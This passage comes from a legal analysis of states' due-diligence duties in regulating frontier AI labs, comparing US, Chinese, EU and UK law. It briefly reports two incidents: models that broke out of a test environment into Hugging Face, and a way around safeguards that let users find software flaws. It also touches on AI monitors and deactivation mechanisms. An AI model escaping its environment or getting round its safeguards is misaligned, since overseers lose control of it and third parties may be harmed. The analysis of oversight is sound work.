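Under the stringent standard, the state would probably have to look to the best safeguards in the industry, even if most labs use weaker ones. The International Court of Justice accepted that cost may be a crucial factor, but tied it to each state's capabilities, so a rich host state could seldom rely on cost. The words "readily available" limit the standard, so the state would have no duty to invent a safeguard. But if no existing technology can control a grave danger, the state still has other means at its disposal, including delaying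 the release.

The Court also expects "prudence and caution" when a protective technology carries its own risks. This would matter when a lab uses one AI model to monitor another, because the monitor may share the other model's flaws. A careful regulator would want that arrangement tested before relying on it.

Coco and Dias suggest building systems to switch off after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades. Druzin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires mechanisms for safe deactivation but call their practical effectiveness debatable. The seabed mining rules offer a precedent. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained in its 2011 opinion that a company must guarantee it has the money and technical ability to comply promptly with emergency orders. If it gives no such guarantee, the sponsoring state must step in. A host state could likewise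 require a lab to show, before training begins, that it can obey an order to stop, including at data centres it rents.

Coco and Dias probably go further than a court would. They say states should avoid using machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and perhaps return to older programs that follow explicit rules. Developers cannot fully explain any leading model, so applying this rule to frontier labs would shut down the industry. The proposal makes more sense as a rule for weapons, one of the chapter's main subjects, than as a measure of what every host state can reasonably do.

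### Benchmarks that bind nobody

In paragraph 287 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must take current standards into account, and that these may come from "binding and non-binding norms", including recommended technical practices. Ordinary diligence would require a host state to consider such standards. Under stringent diligence, a state that chose weaker ones would probably also have to explain why. This last requirement is an inference from paragraph 300, where the Court said that whether and how an element of diligence applies "should be determined objectively".

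Voigt, in Verfassungsblog, takes the narrower view that the Court counted decisions of the climate treaty conferences only if they had become customary law. But paragraph 287 contains no such condition, and the Court discussed custom separately in the next paragraph, as a further use that some decisions may have. The wider reading seems better, and it means that a non-binding text can still help a judge decide what a careful state would have done.

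Four kinds of text could serve this purpose for AI:

- **The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI**, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the most detailed. Labs sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, they agree to assess severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.
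- **Technical standards** come closest to the Court's phrase about recommended norms. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation should manage AI. It deals mostly with procedure, so a lab could follow it and still build a very dangerous model.
- **Summit commitments** carry some political weight. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.
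- **The labs' own safety frameworks** describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one.

The European code would probably be the most persuasive of the four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it, so the United States would find it difficult to argue that the code's measures are impractical. A host state outside the European Union could still object that it had no part in the code and that one region's text is not an international standard. The labs' frameworks also have some value as evidence of what is practical. If one lab already runs a certain test before each release, a government would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have required the test of the others.

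A state's own declarations could also count against it. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Because the declaration prescribes few concrete measures, it would be better evidence of what those governments foresaw than of what they should have done.

### Why a lab's promise would probably fall short

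In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber rejected the idea that a state could meet its obligations and avoid liability just by signing a contract with a mining company. Nauru had hoped a contract would be enough, and its 2010 paper for the International Seabed Authority recounts that someone suggested this in discussions with the Authority. A government might prefer a similar arrangement for AI, leaving safety to the labs' published promises.

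A lab's voluntary promise gives a state less than the contract that the Chamber found insufficient, because a government can enforce a contract, whereas a lab can usually rewrite its own framework without anyone's permission. The analogy is imperfect. The Chamber relied partly on a treaty article that expressly requires laws and regulations, and its objection to secrecy applies less to frameworks that anyone can read.

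The best reason for extending the conclusion to AI is paragraph 239 of the 2011 opinion, where the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it is "inherent" in due diligence that a state must make the company's obligations enforceable. The Tribunal based this on the nature of due diligence and cited no article of the treaty. The 2025 climate opinion also supports the extension. If governments may not decide for themselves how ambitious their climate plans should be, it would be odd if they could let private companies decide how much safety is enough.

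The labs' promises could still be part of an adequate system. Under ordinary diligence, a state might only need to pass a law that requires each lab to follow its own published framework and punishes those that do not. The stringent standard would probably also require the law to set minimum content for the frameworks, because otherwise the lab with the weakest framework would face the weakest legal requirements.

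### Assessment before training and before release

Ordinary diligence would require a host state to make sure that someone assesses the dangers of a hazardous project before it starts. The Court described environmental impact assessment in paragraph 297 as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". Because that rule is limited to environmental risks, extending it to AI is an inference, though a fairly safe one if the duty to prevent applies at all.

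The International Court of Justice allowed states to assess many emitting activities together under general procedures, but wanted individual assessments for "particularly significant proposed individual activities". A host state could likewise set one procedure for ordinary models and require a separate study for each of the largest training runs. The stringent standard would mainly affect those runs, for which the state would have to ensure that the study used the best available science and that someone other than the lab had checked it. Coco and Dias similarly recommend an impartial body of experts and an assessment that covers a system from conception to deployment.

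It is not obvious which stage of an AI project a state should treat as the "proposed activity". Release exposes the most people to a model, but training has dangers too, since someone could steal the finished model or it could act harmfully inside the lab. The most cautious reading would require an assessment before each stage. Military lawyers are expected to review a weapon again whenever its functions change, and a regulator could likewise require a new assessment whenever a model gains new tools or abilities.

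Paragraph 298 mentions "downstream effects", which in climate law include the emissions from burning the oil that a project extracts. For AI, the nearest equivalent is what users do with a model. Paragraph 276 adds that states must consider the combined effects of activities. If five labs each release a model that makes cyberattacks slightly easier, a regulator who judged each release alone might approve all five and miss a large increase in the total danger.

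### Notice to other states

The obligation to notify and consult is the weakest of the elements. In paragraph 299 the Court said that due diligence "sometimes" implies it, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and states need to consult to decide how to prevent that harm. Ordinary diligence would probably require a host state to warn others of a specific danger it knew about, much as Albania should have warned the British ships in Corfu Channel.

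The stringent standard might require the state to fulfil that duty earlier, by sharing the main results of its assessment before a very dangerous model is released. The Court gave this some support when it said that notice is particularly warranted for "information that is necessary for meaningful co-operation". But it was discussing climate change, where most states have agreed by treaty on a common temperature goal.

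A state that permits a pulp mill on a border river has one obvious neighbour to notify, but a frontier model could affect almost every country, and its host state could hardly consult all of them before each release. The host state could publish a summary for everyone and give the details to governments able to act on them, perhaps through their own testing institutes. It might also withhold some information, since Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention of transboundary harm lets a state keep back data vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must still cooperate in good faith. A host state could use that exception to withhold a great deal from a rival host state.

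### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a lab in a rich country plans to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. In tests, the last model could find weaknesses in the software that runs water treatment plants, but only an expert could have turned them into an attack.

Before training begins, the country's law requires the lab to notify a regulator and submit a risk assessment. The regulator reads the assessment, sends it to outside experts, and allows the training run on condition that the lab protects the model from theft and pauses to test it at set points. A court would probably find no breach of due diligence, because large training runs are lawful and the state has examined a foreseeable danger and acted on what it found.

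If the regulator instead files the assessment unread, a court could find that the state failed in its duty to assess the risk, even if training passes without incident. Uruguay and Costa Rica both lost on procedural duties without proof of significant damage. A court would be more hesitant to find a breach of the duty to prevent harm. Coco and Dias think a state breaches that duty only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. But the Seabed Disputes Chamber said in paragraph 210 of its 2011 opinion that customary law does not make damage a condition of responsibility.

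It is also uncertain who could sue at this stage. The International Court of Justice held that states owe their climate obligations to all other states, so even a state that has suffered no damage can demand that a polluting state comply. No court has said the same about AI.

Before release, government testers find that the finished model can guide a moderately skilled attacker through an attack on a water plant. When they try 1,000 times to get such help, a simple filter blocks 900 of the attempts. Adding identity checks on users raises that to 990, and another lab already uses both. The model's developer objects that the checks will drive customers away, and the government accepts the simple filter.

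A court applying ordinary diligence might accept that choice as one of several reasonable options, but under the stringent standard the government would have to explain why it allowed 100 successful attempts when a readily available safeguard would have allowed only 10. The lab's loss of customers would be a poor explanation from a rich state. A better one would be evidence that identity checks would shut out thousands of small water utilities that use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the government had weighed that evidence honestly, a court should be slow to substitute its own judgment.

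**After a serious incident.** Four months later, criminals use the model to contaminate the water supply of a city in another country, and 40 people die. Because the damage is physical, even the narrow definition of cross-border harm covers it.

If the government had required the stronger safeguard, checked that it worked and acted within hours of learning about the attack, a court should find no breach despite the deaths, because the state would have made the best efforts it owed. The victims would have to seek compensation from the criminals or the lab. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how difficult that can be when countries differ over which law applies and how much compensation is due. It draws on nuclear liability and other fields for models of pooled compensation funds.

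If the government had accepted the simple filter merely to protect the lab's sales, a court could find a breach, but compensation would depend on causation. The 2011 opinion requires a causal link between a state's failure and the damage, and this link "cannot be presumed". The International Court of Justice likewise requires a sufficiently direct and certain connection. If the criminals had stolen a real customer's identity and would have passed the stronger checks too, the state could be in breach and still owe no compensation for the 40 deaths.

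The clearest breach would be a failure to warn other states after the attack. The government might learn on the first day how the attack worked but keep silent for three weeks because the lab was worried about its reputation, and a second plant in a third country might then be attacked in the same way. The government would have known of the danger and could easily have given a warning. A court would hardly need the stringent standard to find a breach on those facts, since Corfu Channel would be enough.

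### Does so much detail turn conduct into result?

A host state could object that demands like these turn an obligation of conduct into what is, in practice, an obligation of result. If judges decided which tests a regulator must run and what share of attacks a filter must block, a state would be in breach whenever it fell short, however hard it tried. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw this danger in 2011, when it declined to give sponsoring states specific advice on their measures because courts should keep to their judicial role.

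The objection is weak against most of the measures above. A government can fulfil a duty to assess a model before release even if the model later causes harm. Coco and Dias point out that some rules require a specific result as a form of diligent behaviour, and they give impact assessment as an example. A state that omits the assessment has failed to do something entirely within its control, unlike a state that fails to prevent every attack.

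No regulator can guarantee that a filter will block 99 per cent of attempts by people actively trying to defeat it. A court that made such a threshold the legal minimum would be requiring an outcome rather than diligence. The next generation of models would probably also make the number obsolete, and a government could then meet it while the danger grew.

A court could avoid this by treating detailed standards as evidence of what a careful state does. A host state that rejected the European code's approach to testing, for example, would not be in breach for that reason alone, but it would have to show that its own approach protected people in other countries about as well. The government would still choose the method, as both courts intended, and judges would have something definite to examine.

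## How far the host states' present laws meet that standard

How close a host state's law comes to that standard depends on whether it binds frontier labs, who checks their compliance and with what powers, whether officials can stop a training run or a release, and whether the government discovers dangers itself or only hears of them from the labs. As of December 2026, no major host state does well on all four points.

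As written, European Union law comes closest to meeting the standard. The EU is not a state, but its law applies in France, where the lab Mistral has its headquarters, and to foreign labs that offer their models in the EU.

### What binds the labs

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the binding US rules come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, whether or not they are Californians. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework. The state can therefore enforce a lab's commitments, although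 the lab still decides most of what it commits to.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Its main addition is a new office inside the state's financial regulator, with power to write further rules.

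International law treats the conduct of a country's regional governments as the country's own, so SB 53 counts in favour of the United States. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts. A White House proposal of March 2026 would have Congress override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, a foreign claimant could treat that as a new failure to legislate.

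The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks it must address include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). However, the Act defines systemic risk by reference to a significant impact on the Union's market, so a danger that threatened only people elsewhere might not count.

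China has binding rules on generative AI, but they deal mainly with content. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Article 2 excludes developers that do not serve the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab could therefore train a very capable model and offer it only abroad without coming under the Measures. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

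The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Labs have to obey general laws, such as those on data protection and computer misuse, but any more specific commitments are voluntary.

### Who checks, and with what powers

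Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the clearest legal powers to examine a frontier model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets them out. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Article 92 also allows it to use independent experts and ask for the source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

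Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office's powers over models do not include a right to enter a lab, so officials can examine a model remotely but would have to rely on the company's own account of much of its physical security.

Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, Chinese regulators can inspect a provider, which must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. In an opinion piece, the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, writes that China's government can veto the AI products its citizens use and what those products output. These powers give the state real control, but a regulator can check a chatbot's political answers without finding out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

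SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek penalties but gives no official the power to test a model. The federal government tests models only by agreement. Its testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with five labs by May 2026, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked about safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

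The agency's authority over unfair and deceptive practices covers foreign victims if important conduct took place in the United States, which would help the US government defend its record. But the investigation began only in the summer of 2026 and is not a system of regular inspection. The agency would also have much weaker grounds to act against a lab that described its risks honestly than against one that misled its customers.

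Britain's AI Security Institute probably knows more about frontier models than most regulators, but it tests the models by agreement and cannot compel a lab to cooperate. The Information Commissioner can demand documents and inspect premises, though only to enforce data protection law.

### Stopping a release or a training run

In June 2026 the American government forced two models offline without clear statutory authority. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an American company had reportedly raised concerns about a way around the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not block only foreigners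 at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

It is doubtful that the department had this power. Export law covers the "release" of technology, typically something like source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who asks a model a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an engineer may be able to reconstruct the source code from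 it. Mayer Brown adds that the department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to set aside the directive.

Those doubts matter more in an American court than in an international one, because international law does not let a state excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. A foreign claimant would emphasise that the government evidently had the means to act, since it got two models taken offline within days of their launch. But an export licence is poorly designed for preventing harm abroad. If Anthropic had been able to block foreigners without also blocking Americans, an American criminal could still have used Mythos 5 to attack a hospital in Spain.

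After the June directive, OpenAI limited its own release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. About 20 approved customers received the model at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government cleared a broad launch in July, and argues that the June directive served as a threat to every other lab. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

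Official policy supports that denial. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a president would need a basis in statute to impose such a requirement.

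Officials completed the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework does not restrict open models after release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

The European Union has a firmer legal basis for stopping a release, since Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's power over training is less certain, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that wanted to continue a dangerous training run in France would probably rely on that exclusion.

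Under Article 21 of China's Interim Measures, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service, but the Measures contain no procedure for halting a training run.

Britain could try to use emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But for most kinds of danger, the Act requires a threat of serious damage in the United Kingdom, so it would be of little use if a British-trained model endangered only people abroad. The Information Commissioner can also ban the processing of personal data. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. However, a lab could get such a ban lifted by fixing how it handles personal data, without removing a model's dangerous ability.

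### Where governments get their information

Most governments still depend on the labs to tell them what a new model can do. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the news organisation CalMatters. The office can learn of a danger before the public does, but the Act gives it no power to verify the summaries independently.

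The AI Act requires earlier notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The notice describes the size of the training run but may reveal little about what the finished model can do.

Reporting duties can also fail in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until August, and a developer might argue that it does not cover its own pre-release tests.

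The American executive order provides for a classified process for measuring models, which would give the government some independent knowledge of them. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The process measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside it, although CAISI might still examine the model by agreement.

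The British AI Security Institute's test of July 2026 is the best public example of a state doing its own checks. Chinese regulators can demand explanations from companies and may learn more through informal channels, but outsiders cannot tell how much the regulators know about the gravest risks.

### What the labs have done voluntarily

Several arrangements in autumn 2026 resemble what a stringent standard might require, but no law on frontier models compelled them. A claimant could use them mainly as evidence of what was practicable.

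On 29 September the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. However, nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

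Two of the labs had gone further by letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

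These evaluators may see more than a government tester who receives a model for a few weeks. But they answer to their own organisations, and a state that relied on them would still need access to their findings and someone able to act on those findings. Their presence makes it hard for a government to argue that close outside scrutiny is impossible.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Since a lab can delay a flagship model on safety grounds, a host state could reasonably require such delays. But much currently depends on the company, because SB 53 would have let OpenAI decide most of the standard the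 model had to meet.

The labs' discoveries about cryptography tested the duty to warn other states. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. SB 53 probably did not require them to report the findings as a critical safety incident, because that term covers certain harms, losses of control and deception by a model, and discovering a weakness is none of these.

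Once the government knew, however, it had its own duty under the reasoning of Corfu Channel. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery. After the companies' disclosures, the National Security Agency publicly urged an immediate upgrade of cryptographic standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

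This is fairly good practice, especially since publishing the methods could have helped attackers. A state that heard nothing before the public announcement might still complain that the United States had warned an ally first. The United States could answer that the companies saw no immediate threat to the public and that newer standards already offered protection. That answer would be weaker if the US government had long known that another country's hospitals or power stations were exposed.

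### The four compared

The table gives the position in December 2026 and leaves out the labs' voluntary measures.

| Question | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there binding law on frontier models? | Only in the states: California now, New York from January 2027 | Rules for public services in China, mainly on content | Yes, the AI Act | No, only general law |
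| Who checks, and with what powers? | California can seek penalties; the Trade Commission can demand evidence; federal testing is by agreement | Regulators can inspect providers and demand explanations | The Commission can demand documents and test models, but cannot enter labs | The AI Security Institute tests by agreement; the Information Commissioner can inspect data protection |
| Can the state stop a release or a training run? | It forced two models offline on a disputed legal basis; no clear power over training | It can suspend public services; no specific procedure for training | It can restrict or withdraw a model; power over training is doubtful | No specific power over either |
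| Does the state discover dangers itself? | Partly, through voluntary tests and classified assessment of cyber abilities | Unclear from outside; company filings are one source | Partly; it relies on reports but can run evaluations | Yes, where labs cooperate |

### What a claimant would attack and what each state would answer

**European Union.** EU law would give a claimant the least to challenge. Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice, so the claimant would have to sue a member state, most obviously France. It could argue that the AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly, exempts defence and national security, and leaves dangerous training largely unregulated until a model reaches the market. It could also point to the size of the Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts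 Sunday with a 36-person team*).

France could answer that a safeguard built into a model to protect Europeans usually protects everyone else from its misuse too. It could also show a court a statute, a regulator and penalties, which together come close to the national system described in paragraph 281 of the climate opinion. That would probably satisfy ordinary diligence. Under the stringent standard, the result would depend on what the Commission does with its powers, because the tribunal in the *South China Sea* arbitration found China in breach even though it had a relevant law, which it had not enforced.

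**United Kingdom.** A claimant would begin with the 2024 King's Speech, in which ministers recognised that the most powerful models called for binding requirements. More than two years later, a lab can still refuse to let the government test its model. The Seabed Disputes Chamber considered that due diligence inherently requires a state to make companies' obligations enforceable, but Britain imposes almost no specific obligations on labs.

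The government would answer that its institute looks for evidence more actively than most regulators and that Google DeepMind also has to comply with European Union law when it sells there. The first point is good, since Britain could show that it had actively pursued scientific information, as paragraph 283 requires. But testing would not help if a lab withheld its model or ignored the results. Britain would have a weak case under the stringent standard, and perhaps under the ordinary one if a court thought the danger serious enough to require legislation. Unlike the United States and China, it also accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, with reservations, so it runs a practical risk of being sued there.

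**China.** A claimant's best target would be the gap in Article 2 of the Interim Measures. China's main binding rules cover services offered to the public at home, but the duty to prevent concerns harm to people in other countries. A claimant injured by a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights would ask what the government had required of the lab before release, and would cite the 2025 governance framework as proof that officials had foreseen the danger.

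China could reply that international law does not oblige it to pass a dedicated AI statute and that its authorities have considerable influence over Chinese companies. That argument could count against it, because under the Bosnia Genocide test a court expects more of a state with more influence. China would need to produce evidence that it had used its influence to have dangerous abilities tested or removed before release. Without that evidence, its inspection powers would appear extensive but directed at the wrong danger.

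The United States would be the most important case because it hosts so many of the leading labs. A claimant would argue that the federal government has no statute that binds the labs, keeps its testing framework secret and relies on promises that a company can abandon. In June, Representative Lori Trahan described the limits on new models as "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne. The claimant could add that Washington has tried to weaken the state laws that do bind the labs.

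The American government would argue that due diligence leaves it free to choose its means, and it could cite its action in June, its agreements with the labs, the Trade Commission's investigation and its warning to Britain about cryptography. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of inaction, and on cyber dangers it might satisfy ordinary diligence. It is much weaker against the stringent standard, because a lab can decline the federal tests and nobody outside the government can check how officials decide which models are safe enough. Even Anthropic, which lost two models to the June directive, accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, so the dispute is largely about the process.

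Three federal proposals would close much of the gap, though none was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in how far they go:

- The revised **FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new one leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals.
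- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It too relies on independent verifiers.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the labs use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases their capabilities.

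The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the stringent standard because officials would test models themselves and could intervene before release. FRONTIER might satisfy ordinary diligence if the regulator used its power to block models, but without binding standards a court would find it harder to tell when the regulator should have acted.

Proposing a bill does not discharge a duty, and in litigation these three might help the claimant more than the government, because they show that American legislators had identified the missing powers and thought them workable. If Congress rejected all three and a model later caused the kind of disaster they were meant to prevent, the United States would have to explain what it did instead. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency power to halt a model would be available almost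 immediately. Until the rest applied, a court would judge the government on how it used that power and on what it could still persuade the labs to do.
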